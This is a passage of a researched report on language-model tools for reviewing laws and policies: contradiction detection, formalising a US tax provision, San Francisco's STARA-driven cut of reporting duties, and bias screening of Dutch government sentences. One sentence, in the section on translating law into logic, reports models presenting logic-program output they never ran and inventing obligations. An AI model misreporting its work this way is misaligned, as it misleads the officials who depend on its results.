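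Precision was also much lower than on planted contradictions. Of the 30 candidates from the defence manual that went into this review, two were real, or about 7%. Much of the difference is probably because real contradictions are rare. Without the 100 planted ones, GPT-5.1's only flags on the local government's policies would have been its five wrong ones, and its precision would have been zero.

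The scoring rules also favour CLASH slightly. An inserted clause sometimes conflicts, or seems to conflict, with a clause other than its intended partner. The researchers did not count these pairs as false flags, because they result from the experiment and would not occur in an ordinary manual. That is reasonable, but the model may have flagged some of them by mistake, so the true precision could be lower than 93.8%.

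The test contradictions may also differ in kind from real ones. The researchers created a set number of each of seven types, including changed numbers, moved deadlines and reversed permissions, and made about half of them obvious. Real contradictions build up through years of separate revisions, and nobody knows how common each type is. On the local government's policies, recall was 12 to 22 points lower for subtle contradictions than for obvious ones. If real contradictions are mostly subtle, recall on them would be lower than the table shows.

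Most research in this area shares the problem of relying on synthetic cases. A 2024 review by Schumann and Marx Gómez, cited by Sami and colleagues, covered 46 studies of conflicts in regulations and found that 87% of the cases were synthetic. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) uses real contracts, but its errors are also planted. Some of them remove a consumer protection that the law requires, so a reader can detect them only by knowing the law as well as the contract.

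Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, generated the documents as well as the contradictions. A model wrote 50 legal documents for an imaginary aerospace company, then picked a firm statement in a document and worked a contradiction of it into the text. Human evaluators noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases, so planted errors are not always easy for people to find. The documents also contained some unintended conflicts, so people need to check the ground truth even in a fully artificial test.

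*LegalWiz*'s best detector combined a language inference model with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. It reached an F1 of 89.5% within a document and 70.9% between documents, consistent with the gap in CLASH. GPT-4o alone scored 75.3% and 46.9%. In one false positive, the combined detector flagged a contradiction between a sentence saying that the system automatically sends out a summary upon submission and another saying that two people must approve it before submission. Staff can obey both rules by getting approval first.

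Mantravadi and colleagues also separate the contradictions that outside evidence can settle from those it can't. If one clause gives 30 days' notice and another gives 90, a statute requiring 90 shows that the first clause needs correcting. Without such a statute, a reviewer knows only that the clauses conflict, and someone has to find out what the policy was meant to be.

### Ten privacy policies with no planted errors

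A test on real documents gave much lower scores. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, gave ten popular apps' privacy policies to GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose in January 2026 as the best public models. Both companies have since released newer models. Each model received a whole policy with either a simple prompt to find contradictions or a detailed prompt that also defined them, for example as a promise not to collect personal information alongside a statement that the app collects email addresses.

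Two of the researchers checked all 120 contradictions that the models reported, counting borderline cases as false alarms. They found that 18 (15%) were real.

| Model and prompt | Flags | Real contradictions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, simple | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 19 | 5 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple | 35 | 6 | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed | 28 | 7 | 25.0% |

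The rows add up to more than the totals, presumably because the researchers counted a contradiction once when several runs found it.

Defining a contradiction in the prompt greatly improved the results, especially for GPT-5.2, which raised fewer than half as many flags and found one more real problem. With the simple prompt, a model flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions, although these statements are compatible. Adding a worked example to the detailed prompt did not consistently improve the results further.

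The models rarely made up the passages they quoted. Between 92% and 98% of the quoted sentences closely matched the policy, and the mismatches that the researchers examined came from shortened or merged sentences. The wrong flags came from judging that two passages conflict when they don't, so a reviewer who only confirms that both quotations are in the text would accept nearly all of those flags. A person has to judge again whether the passages conflict.

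Only three of the 18 real contradictions turned up in more than one run. Aryal and colleagues conclude that combining models and prompts gives better coverage, but it also gives reviewers more flags to check. At ten minutes a flag, checking all 120 would take 20 hours and yield 18 real contradictions. If each run missed most of what the others found, the four together probably missed some too. Recall is unknown because nobody made a complete list of the contradictions in the ten policies.

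The older tools did worse. PolicyLint, which uses language-processing rules that predate current models, raised five flags, all wrong. PoliGraph, which filters PolicyLint's results, rejected all five and reported nothing. Those rejections were correct, but an official who took the empty report to mean the policies were consistent would have been wrong.

The percentages may not apply to government rules, because privacy policies are company documents and firms may keep some of their wording vague on purpose. But the conditions were closer to those in a drafting office than the conditions in the tests with planted errors were, because the text was real and nobody knew in advance what was wrong with it.

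### A known inconsistency in the US tax code

The tests so far asked a model to judge whether two passages conflict. Another approach is to translate the law into formal rules and have software work out their consequences. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* tested both approaches on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts part of the profit from selling a main home.

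The exemption covers up to $250,000 for one person, or $500,000 for a couple who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. To qualify in full, people must generally have owned and lived in the home for two years. If they sell early for a reason such as a new job, the law reduces the limit in proportion to the time completed. The reduction applies to the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but the law doesn't specify which one applies when only one spouse has completed the two years.

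In the test case, a husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell it a year later because her workplace changes. If each spouse has a separate limit, he can exclude $250,000 of the profit from tax and she can exclude half of that, for a total of $375,000. If the reduction applies to the joint limit and her one year counts for both, they can exclude half of $500,000, or $250,000. On a profit of $400,000, the couple would owe tax on $25,000 under the first reading and $150,000 under the second.

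The problem was already known. *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky, 2026) demonstrates it partly with an automated theorem prover, a program that checks what follows from formal statements. The Treasury and the tax authority had also dealt with it by issuing a regulation that adds the spouses' separate limits. The researchers could therefore use it as ground truth, but they could not measure precision with only one known problem.

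The researchers gave GPT-4o the section with three prompts. When they asked for any inconsistencies, it missed the one they were looking for. When they said that two rules seemed to apply in the same situation and sometimes gave different results, it reported a different pair of rules. It succeeded only when they quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable" and said that it seemed inconsistent. That prompt located the problem, so the model only had to explain it. Attaching a formal version of the rules did not change which prompts worked. They ran each prompt once in the main test. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a newer one might well find the phrase unaided.

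Whether more recent models report a contradiction also depends on what they are asked to do. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six recent models tax cases in which the stated facts contradicted each other. The strongest models calculated an answer without mentioning the conflict, but reported it when asked to check the same cases instead of solving them. These contradictions were in the facts and not in the law. Even so, if a model summarises a draft or calculates someone's benefit under it without mentioning a problem, an official should not assume that it checked for one.

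### What the logic program found

In the logic language Prolog, a user writes facts, such as how long each spouse has owned the home, and rules, such as the one for a full exemption. The software then works out what follows from them, giving the same answer each time. GPT-4o wrote the first Prolog version of section 121 and, when asked to check it, flagged that some rules were missing. The researchers ran the code, fed the error messages back to the model and repeated this until the program worked.

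The program ran, but it did not represent the law correctly. GPT-5 later compared it with code that Lawsky had published and found four faults:

- It contained only one of the two readings, so it had nothing to compare.
- It reduced the exemption by the time spent living in the home. The law uses the shortest of three periods: ownership, residence and the time since the person last claimed the exemption.
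- It reduced the exemption even for people who had completed the full two years.
- It let one spouse's history count for both.

The first version could not have found the inconsistency because it contained only one reading of the law. The corrected version found it because the researchers already knew of a second reading and had added it. So the study does not show that translating a law into Prolog reveals unknown problems. A drafter or a model still has to notice that the wording allows more than one reading.

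The researchers then used the program to see how far the problem extended, varying the time since one spouse had last claimed the exemption and keeping the other conditions fixed. If that time is P months, up to 24, the separate limits add up to $250,000 + $250,000 × P/24, and the reduced joint limit is $500,000 × P/24. The difference, $250,000 × (1 − P/24), shrinks each month and reaches zero at 24. At one month, the couple could exempt $260,417 under one reading and $20,833 under the other. A drafter could use this calculation to see whom an ambiguous phrase affects and by how much, which a model's written explanation does not reliably show.

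Even this result depends on how the spouses' periods are combined when the reduction applies to the joint limit, which the law doesn't specify. In the test case, using the shorter period gives $250,000 and using the longer one gives $500,000. Using the average gives $375,000, the same as adding the separate limits, so the inconsistency disappears. Whoever writes the formal version has to decide which of these methods to include.

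Lawsky argues that programmers should not make such decisions for the legislature. In standard logic, a contradiction allows a program to prove anything, but in law it means only that someone needs to give further guidance. She wants Congress, the courts or the agencies to resolve it, and software that applies the law to follow their answer. A program that reviews a draft should instead keep the competing readings separate and show them to the drafter while the words are still easy to change.

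### Errors in translating law into logic

The translation is the weak point because a program can run without errors and still apply the wrong rule. Any tool that tests what a rule means has this risk. LawVM, the program that replays amendments, avoids it because it only reconstructs a law's wording.

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked a model to translate four statements into code. They accepted three wrong translations and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. One was supposed to measure the distance to a satellite but ignored its altitude. The test was small, but it is a clear example of automation bias. The researchers were studying translation errors, yet they accepted wrong code because it ran and looked sensible.

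*Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models also invented assumptions, including obligations with no basis in the source text. Some reported results that looked like a logic program's output, though they had not run the code. In the same tests, about a quarter of the code that Anthropic's Claude wrote for such a program contained errors, mostly technical ones that are easy to notice because they stop the program from running. An invented obligation is more dangerous because the program will treat it as law.

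Comparing several translations of the same rule can expose some mistakes. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. A program searched for cases where two trees gave different answers. It found at least one such case for about half of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare. Pairs with more matching parts were hardly more likely to give the same answers.

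Some disagreements came from simple errors. A consumer-law rule treats a contract term as "not individually negotiated" under either of two conditions, but Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, required both. Other disagreements reflected real doubt about the law. The models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police. Their answers depended on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or covers only lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and a civil-society group also disagree on this question.

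The second kind is more useful to someone reviewing a draft. If several models read a clause in two ways, courts and officials may too, and the drafter can still reword it. The method turns each disagreement into a short story about an invented person or company, so a lawyer can judge it without reading the logic. Vernie and Grabmair suggest comparing a law before and after an amendment in the same way, to find unintended effects.

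But the comparison can't show an error that all the models share. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) has a similar limitation. It translates Texas statutes into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two logical versions match. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will probably lack it too, and the two logical versions will match even though both are wrong. Like Vernie and Grabmair's test, it also handles each rule separately, so neither method examines contradictions between sections or definitions that one section borrows from another.

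Newer models translate rules into programs more accurately. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had several models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with a separate function for each box on the form. They tested the programs on tax returns that accountants had prepared and that the models had not seen. GPT-5.5's first attempt got 17.5% of the returns right, and GPT-6's got 95%.

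The researchers then ran each program on a different set of returns for which they knew the correct value of every box. When a program got a box wrong, the model rewrote the function for that box. After this repair, GPT-5.5's program completed 95% of unseen returns correctly, and GPT-6's completed all of them correctly. Without writing a program, GPT-6 completed 38% of returns correctly, or 66% with web search.

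Tax forms are easier to translate than statutes because officials have already settled most questions of interpretation in the instructions. On a form for home sales, the couple would simply add their separate limits, so even a perfect translation of the form would not contain the inconsistency in section 121. The repair step also needs returns with known answers, and a draft law has none. Its drafters could write some by listing a few typical people and what each should receive or pay. They would have to base these answers on the policy's aims, because answers based on the draft's wording would repeat its mistakes.

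## San Francisco's search for outdated reporting duties

San Francisco's laws require city departments to write more than 500 different reports. One, due every two years, covered zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all such racks by 2025. Such duties are hard to find because the city's codes and the resolutions of its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, total almost 16 million words. The City Attorney's Office and RegLab, a Stanford University research group, used a model to list every reporting duty. City staff then chose which ones to propose cutting, and in July 2026 the board passed an ordinance that removed about 140.

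### From commissions to reports

The project began with a list of city commissions. In November 2024, voters approved a task force to recommend which commissions to merge or abolish, but nobody knew how many the city had. The City Attorney's Office had listed 132 bodies in 2022, and a civil grand jury found more two years later. Keyword searches were slow because a "commission" could also be called a board, council or working group, and many passages only mention a body that another law created.

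RegLab searched for San Francisco's outdated reporting duties with STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, which Surani, Gailmard and colleagues describe in *What Is the Law?* STARA found all 111 commissions already known to fit the city's definition, and 33 more.

The office then used STARA to search city law for every written report required from a department and found 528, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The number has roughly tripled from about 177 in 2000, while the city's workforce grew by about 10%, as Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) note in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*. The real increase was slightly smaller, because the figure for 2000 leaves out duties repealed before the search, but the researchers know of few such repeals. City Attorney David Chiu said that, given the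 length of the code, his office would probably never have undertaken the project without STARA.

RegLab has since examined 500 million words of state law from all 50 states, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*.

### How STARA reads a legal code

STARA first splits a code into its smallest numbered parts. For federal law, it uses structural labels in the files the House of Representatives publishes. For San Francisco's codes, it looks for patterns in the text that mark where each part begins. It records each part's place in the hierarchy, including the section and chapter above it and any subsections below. It then joins short parts and divides long ones to make passages of about 1,000 words. In the researchers' experiments, passages under 100 words often lacked context, and the model could not reliably handle passages over 2,000 words.

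STARA then adds up to four things to each passage:

- the headings above it, which show where it belongs in the code
- the legal definitions of terms it uses
- the opening words of the sentence, if the passage is an item in a list
- any later words that limit or change its meaning.

The hierarchy determines which definitions apply. For example, Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for all of Chapter 41, so STARA attaches those definitions only to provisions in that chapter, even if provisions elsewhere use the same words.

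A federal provision, 22 U.S.C. § 9682(a)(1)(C), shows how a passage can mislead a model that reads it alone. It is only a phrase about the savings and costs of moving agencies into "the Corporation". It does not identify the corporation or order anyone to report anything. A general-purpose search system would probably add the neighbouring paragraphs, which mention a plan and a duty to consult Congress about it, but not the sentence that requires the plan. A model could easily conclude that the provision has nothing to do with reporting.

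STARA adds the start of the sentence, which orders the President to send congressional committees a reorganization plan within 120 days of 5 October 2018. It also adds the definition of the Corporation, which is the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal body. This context shows that the phrase is part of a reporting duty. The duty is probably outdated, since the deadline passed in February 2019.

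To start a search, a user describes what to look for and can supply examples. A model expands the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter then narrows the code to several thousand candidates, which saves computing costs but can drop a provision with unusual wording. Users can skip the filter and search the whole code. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, then compares each candidate with the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts any details the user wants, such as the penalty for a crime.

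### Accuracy against existing lists

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists.

| Search | Ground truth | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | A 2019 survey by researchers at two think tanks | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Reports to Congress | The House Clerk's list | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
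| San Francisco commissions | The city's list | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The often-quoted precision of 98% and recall of 99.8% come from a search for federal crimes. The search that found San Francisco's 528 reports has no published score. The most similar search looked for reports to Congress, but it used federal files with better structural labels than the city's.

The existing lists were incomplete, so a result missing from them was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers therefore estimated precision by checking 50 random results from each search. A precision of 98% means that 49 of the 50 were correct, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 89% to almost 100%. Surani and colleagues' project page gives 96% in one table and 98% in another, a difference of one provision in the sample. Only about a quarter of the crimes STARA listed were new, so a random 50 would include about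 13 of them, which is a small sample for checking the claim that STARA found 514 crimes the survey had missed.

The measure of recall has a different weakness. The 2019 survey found crimes by searching for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA's filter also uses keywords. Both could miss a crime with unusual wording, and that omission would not lower STARA's recall score.

The researchers also tried three commercial tools on the search for federal crimes. They made three attempts with each, and the table shows each tool's attempt with the highest recall.

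| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89.0% | 14.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 113 | 41.5% | 7.2% |

Westlaw, a legal database, also listed 121 provisions that do not exist. The two Deep Research products search the web and write a report on what they find, so they were poorly suited to listing every crime in a code of more than 32 million words. All three products were early versions.

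STARA's high recall seems to come mostly from having a model read every candidate. When Surani and colleagues gave the model just the text and basic instructions, recall was still 99.0%, but precision was 58%. Detailed criteria and examples raised precision to 76%, and adding the opening and closing words of sentences raised it to 96%. An office could therefore find nearly all the relevant provisions by having an ordinary model read each candidate separately, but about four in ten of the provisions it flagged would be irrelevant.

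In another comparison, two city employees spent about two hours looking for commissions in the Administrative Code. One found 21 of the 35 known commissions and the other found 30. STARA searched all the codes and resolutions in 20 minutes, for 86 cents of computing. Surani and colleagues estimate that a full manual search would take at least eight hours and cost about $3,000. But the 86 cents excludes the cost of having people check the results and merge duplicates, which STARA does not do itself.

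### LaborBench and errors in the experts' list

Afane, Hariri and colleagues gave STARA a harder test in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, presented in March 2026. They used LaborBench, a set of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states, such as whether a state can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from tables that the US Department of Labor publishes every year, after its attorneys spend more than six months reading state laws. The test is difficult partly because states express the same rule in very different words.

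Accuracy here means the share of all questions that a system answered correctly.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best general-purpose system tested earlier | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the ground truth | 92% | 94% | 89% |

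Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background, which made its test harder. Lexis+ accepted the full text, but in a separate check, 12 of its 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

STARA answered yes 181 times where the department's tables indicated no. The researchers read the law behind each answer and concluded that STARA was right in 135 cases. West Virginia's code, for example, allows the state to deduct food-stamp debts, but the tables omitted this power. In the other 46 cases, STARA misread the law 44 times and cited the wrong state twice. In Michigan, it mistook a power to share information about food stamps for a power to deduct debts. Many of the 44 misreadings involved expired rules that were still printed in the code, and the questions did not specify whether those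 counted.

Some of the department's omissions could affect what people owe. Its tables listed financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep benefits paid to them by mistake. The state's code also allows this when recovering the money would be unfair, or when the employer pressured the person into the claim.

The tables' errors were about as common as STARA's misses. If half of the department's answers were yes, as the first row of the table implies, its attorneys had found at most about 86% of the provisions they should have found. STARA's recall after the corrections was 89%. It missed 69 provisions. Of these, 24 were on two questions where the keyword filter sometimes removed the relevant passage before it reached the model, and a few others were in regulations, which STARA did not search.

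STARA's developers took part in both studies. Daniel Ho, RegLab's director, is an author of both papers and helped create LaborBench. The researchers who decided the department was wrong were therefore grading their own group's tool. Outsiders can look up the laws the researchers cite, but some of the decisions are debatable. For example, the researchers counted Minnesota as having a programme that lets unemployed people start a business while on benefits, because they judged a scheme with a different name to be equivalent.

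The correction method also favoured STARA. The researchers rechecked only the answers on which STARA and the department disagreed, so a recheck could turn an apparent STARA error into a correct answer, but a mistake that both had made still counted as correct.

The researchers did not recheck all the answers from the commercial tools either, so STARA's 92% is not comparable with Westlaw's 58% or Lexis+'s 64%. They checked all the apparent false positives on three questions, and found that STARA was right in 7 of 9, Lexis+ in 3 of 8 and Westlaw in 5 of 47. If Westlaw's rate held across the whole test, correcting for it would raise Westlaw's accuracy by less than four percentage points, so STARA would probably still be well ahead.

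Tests of any tool that reviews drafts can have the same problem with their ground truth. Suppose a draft has 20 errors and the experts list only 17. A tool that flags exactly those 20 gets a precision of 85%, while one that misses the same three errors as the experts gets a perfect score. As tools improve, more of their apparent false flags are likely to be the experts' mistakes. A fairer test would have outside lawyers judge the disputed answers from every tool without knowing where each came from. The lawyers would also recheck a random sample of the answers on which the tools and the experts agreed.

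### Choosing which reports to cut

STARA listed the reports that city law requires, and people decided which were no longer useful. The City Attorney's Office first set aside 40 of the 528 reports because the city's charter or voter-approved measures required them, or because they had recently been removed or were already under revision. It asked departments which of the remaining 488 they no longer produced, could combine with others or thought served no purpose. It then proposed deleting 140 and changing 34, mostly by merging them or making them less frequent. These 174 were about 36% of the 488.

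Some outdated duties are obvious from the text. The first version of the ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Various Codes*, deleted a section requiring the Controller to report on an efficiency plan by the end of 1991. But the code doesn't show that the newspaper racks are gone or that nobody reads a particular report. Departments know more about this, though they have an interest in writing fewer reports. Residents and journalists who use the reports might have given different answers. Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that everyone but the public had been able to weigh in, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

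This division of work limited the harm that STARA's errors could do. If it missed an outdated duty, the duty stayed in force. If it listed something that was not a reporting duty, a lawyer or the department could notice. Wrongly deleting a useful report was a bigger risk, but STARA did not decide which reports to delete.

Even when officials agree that a report is useless, the legislature has to act to end it. The Federal Reserve must report to Congress every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government stopped making these coins for circulation in 2012. The Federal Reserve has recommended ending the report since then, but Surani and colleagues note that Congress has not done so.

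### What the Board of Supervisors enacted

Chiu introduced the 351-page ordinance in June 2025. A revised version replaced it in July, and a committee took it up in June 2026, according to the legislation tracker SF Quorum. By then it had grown to 362 pages and also made other changes, such as removing references to library fines that no longer existed.

The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, told the committee that the official summary did not mention every change. She and a member of her staff had trouble working out what some passages changed, according to Mission Local's *S.F. supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had used Claude to understand the ordinance. This may have helped her find changes that the summary left out, but she could not easily have checked whether Claude had left some out too. On 30 June the board postponed its vote for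 two weeks.

Melgar had asked whether the city still needed to check that women were paid the same as men. The board dropped the section on equal pay reports from the ordinance, but another ordinance had already removed the requirement to produce them, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The lawyers also had to replace a section on transport because of another recent change. Because the law kept changing while the ordinance was pending, a list from 2025 was no longer enough to determine what the text should be in 2026.

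Other amendments restored reports. The human resources director must still report twice a year on sexual harassment complaints, and the Office of Small Business must still report on the businesses it helps. The police and the district attorney must also keep sharing data on domestic violence with the Department on the Status of Women (Mission Local, 2026). All 11 supervisors voted for the amendments on 14 July.

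The ordinance passed its first vote that day by seven to four, and the board adopted it on 21 July. According to the Public Press, it eliminated about 140 reports. That matches the number of deletions proposed in 2025, so the figure may include reports that the board restored. The ordinance also replaced quarterly figures on building, health, fire and planning violations with annual ones.

The most disputed change reduced how often the Controller must audit departments' use of surveillance technology. The audit had been annual since the 2019–20 financial year, and the ordinance requires it only once every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder, who voted against the ordinance, said frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. A model can find the clause that sets the frequency, but deciding how closely to watch the city's use of surveillance is a political choice.

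Melgar also voted no. She agreed with most of the changes but objected to putting so many in one ordinance. Board President Rafael Mandelman, who sponsored the ordinance, said the code needed much more cutting. Calvillo has said she will send overly complex legislation back to the City Attorney's Office to divide into "bite-sized ordinances". Supervisors could then vote on newspaper racks and surveillance audits separately.

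## Screening Dutch government texts for biased wording

Two groups of researchers have tested whether models can identify biased sentences in Dutch government documents. The model receives one sentence at a time and labels it as biased or not biased. Careful readers often disagree about whether a sentence is biased, and they can't look up the answer the way a lawyer can look up whether San Francisco's code requires a report.

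For *Detecting Linguistic Bias in Government Documents Using Large Language Models* (2025), De Swart, Den Hengst and Chen collected thousands of sentences, asked officials to label them for bias, and trained small language models on the labelled sentences. Milena de Swart worked at the Dutch education ministry, which supported the project together with the interior ministry. In *The "10th Juror"* (2026), Miao, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences to test a more elaborate system, in which a model examines each sentence from the standpoint of several social groups before giving a verdict. Miao and colleagues work at Chinese universities, and their paper does not mention involvement by any Dutch government body.

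### The definition of a biased sentence

Both groups use essentially the same definition. A sentence is biased if it meets either of these conditions:

- It contains a prohibited term, unless it quotes the term or uses it to explain or criticise harmful language.
- It shows stereotyping, exclusion, a power imbalance or prejudice, openly or by implication, and this targets a specific social group that the sentence names or clearly implies.

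De Swart and colleagues took their 120 terms from guides to inclusive language in museums and cultural policy. Only some of the terms are prohibited, and whether the rest are biased depends on context. "Influx" is harmless in a sentence about containers arriving by rail, but the researchers count "2022 showed a large influx of refugees" as biased. Under their guidelines, praise can also be biased, as in "Women are more emotionally mature", which implies that men are less so.

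A simple word search can't make these distinctions. Labour market authorities have looked for illegal discrimination in job adverts by searching for terms such as "young" or "male". As Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Discrimination in Job Vacancies*, such searches also catch "we are a young company".

A draft benefits policy might say, "The handicapped often cannot manage their own money, so a relative must countersign the application." The Dutch word *gehandicapte* (handicapped person) is on the prohibited list, and the sentence neither quotes nor criticises it, so the sentence is biased. If the drafter used the recommended alternative, "people with disabilities", the sentence would still be biased because it stereotypes the whole group as incapable. The drafter could remove the stereotype by limiting the rule to applicants with a court-appointed financial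 guardian. But that would change who needs a countersignature, so it is a decision about the policy as well as its wording.

Other sentences have no clear answer, such as "Newcomers who do not speak Dutch need extra help to find work." It names a group but contains no prohibited term, so whether it is biased depends on whether it stereotypes or excludes that group. Two readers can apply the definition properly and still disagree. One may see a plain fact that justifies paying for language courses, while the other may object that the sentence treats newcomers as the problem and ignores employers who could hire people with little Dutch.

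### How officials labelled the sentences

De Swart and colleagues searched documents from the Dutch House of Representatives since 2010, mainly ministerial notes, reports and explanatory memoranda, and found 12,076 different sentences that contained a listed term. Fourteen government employees who specialise in discrimination, racism or bias volunteered to label a sample. They could mark a sentence as biased, not biased, unsure or unsuitable for the dataset, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss difficult cases. Annotators later revisited the sentences marked unsure. The final dataset has 3,747 sentences, though the paper also gives the number as 3,632. The annotators labelled 948 of them, about 25%, as biased.

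To measure agreement, the researchers took 255 annotations by three of the most experienced annotators and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Here it was 0.35. If these annotators called 25% of the sentences biased, as in the whole dataset, two of them would agree by chance 62% of the time, and a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they actually agreed about 75% of the time. On the same assumption, when one annotator called a sentence biased, another would have done the same in only about 51% of cases.

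The annotators were not unusually careless, as comparable datasets of English news and encyclopedia sentences have kappas between 0.21 and 0.38. Many of the disputes were about fine points. For example, one sentence began "The Tax Authority is working with affected parents", and "parents" could be read as excluding other caregivers. If the scheme covers only parents, the word is accurate and a broader one would mislead people. A model that receives only the sentence cannot determine whom the scheme covers.

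Because of this disagreement, one expert's labels would score an F1 of about 0.51 if another expert's labels were treated as the ground truth. A model with a higher F1 has learned to reproduce the dataset's labels, but that does not make it a better judge of bias than the experts.

### Fine-tuned and general models

De Swart and colleagues fine-tuned several small language models, training them further on labelled examples. The best of these was BERTje, a Dutch model that assigns a label and does not write text. They also gave two general OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, the definition and each sentence, but no examples.

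BERTje has a published F1 of 0.812. It correctly identified 93% of the unbiased sentences but only 63% of the biased ones. If a quarter of the test sentences were biased, those rates would give a precision of about 75% and an F1 of about 0.69 on biased sentences. The published F1 therefore probably also includes performance on unbiased sentences, so the 63% is more useful to an office that wants to find biased wording.

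The researchers then tested the models on unfamiliar terms by removing 12 rare terms from the training data and testing on the sentences that contained them. BERTje's F1 fell to 0.554, about the same as GPT-3.5 (0.559) and GPT-4o mini (0.550). According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuned models significantly outperform general ones, but the paper's table gives the general models' scores only for the unseen terms, where there was no real difference. The test was also small, since only 69 sentences in the dataset contained those terms.

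Even among terms in its training data, BERTje classified every test sentence correctly for some and none correctly for "newcomer". De Swart and colleagues conclude that an office would have to retrain such a model as new loaded terms appear. In *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, Strazda and Spanakis (2025) found that BERTje itself also shows substantial social bias.

### How the 10th Juror system reaches a verdict

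Miao and colleagues wanted a system that could handle new terms and groups not on any list. Their system, MARS-Gov, uses a general model and needs no training on the labelled sentences. Its "jurors" and "judge" are separate prompts to the same model.

The system first searches a collection of guidance that includes Dutch equal-treatment law, anti-discrimination policy, official writing guides and notes on the dataset's categories. It matches on both keywords and meaning, then adds the text surrounding each passage it finds. The model condenses this material into three to six points, with an instruction not to give a verdict yet. For the countersigning sentence, the points might include the advice to write "people with disabilities".

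The system then uses a prompt called the Scout to identify which social groups the sentence mentions or affects, again without assessing whether it is biased. It always includes nine standpoints: disability, migration, colonialism, religion, gender, LGBTQ+ people, culture, education and class, and welfare. If the Scout finds a group outside these nine, the system creates a temporary juror for it. In the countersigning example, that group might be relatives who care for a disabled person. The paper's title refers to this extra juror, though the system can create several if a sentence affects several unlisted groups.

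Each juror receives the sentence and the guidance, and returns:

- a label, which can be biased, possibly biased, not biased or uncertain
- a confidence level and a risk rating
- the words or evidence that support the label
- a short analysis.

A juror must not call a sentence biased just because it contains a listed word. If it can't point to a specific signal in the sentence or the guidance, it has to answer "uncertain". An official can check the signal a juror points to, but the earlier test on privacy policies showed that a model can quote a text accurately and still misjudge it.

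Under fixed rules, the sentence then gets a closer look if the Scout's confidence is high enough, if several jurors report weaker but consistent signs of bias, or if any juror's answer is missing or unreadable. The system clears the rest, about 65% of sentences, as unbiased.

For the remaining sentences, the judge prompt contains the definition, the guidance and all the jurors' reports. The model must return a yes-or-no label with a reason of up to three sentences, giving most weight to quoted wording and to signals that several jurors share. The prompt rules out "simple majority voting", which would work badly because most jurors represent groups that a given sentence does not concern. On the countersigning sentence, the disability juror would probably answer "biased" and most of the others "not biased", so a vote would clear a sentence that meets the definition in two ways.

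The same design gives a lone juror a lot of influence. The prompt for a temporary juror tells it to report possible bias even when the others consider the risk low. The judge is supposed to reject a weak report, but it is the same model as the juror and may make the same mistake.

### Scores on the Dutch sentences

The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with increasingly elaborate instructions, alongside the figures Miao and colleagues give for BERTje.

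| System | F1 | Unbiased sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, simple prompt | 0.664 | 15.2% |
| Gemini, prompt with 12 worked examples | 0.743 | 9.6% |
| Gemini, guidance and all steps in one prompt | 0.812 | 6.7% |
| Gemini in MARS-Gov | 0.880 | 2.5% |
| BERTje, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 3.1% |

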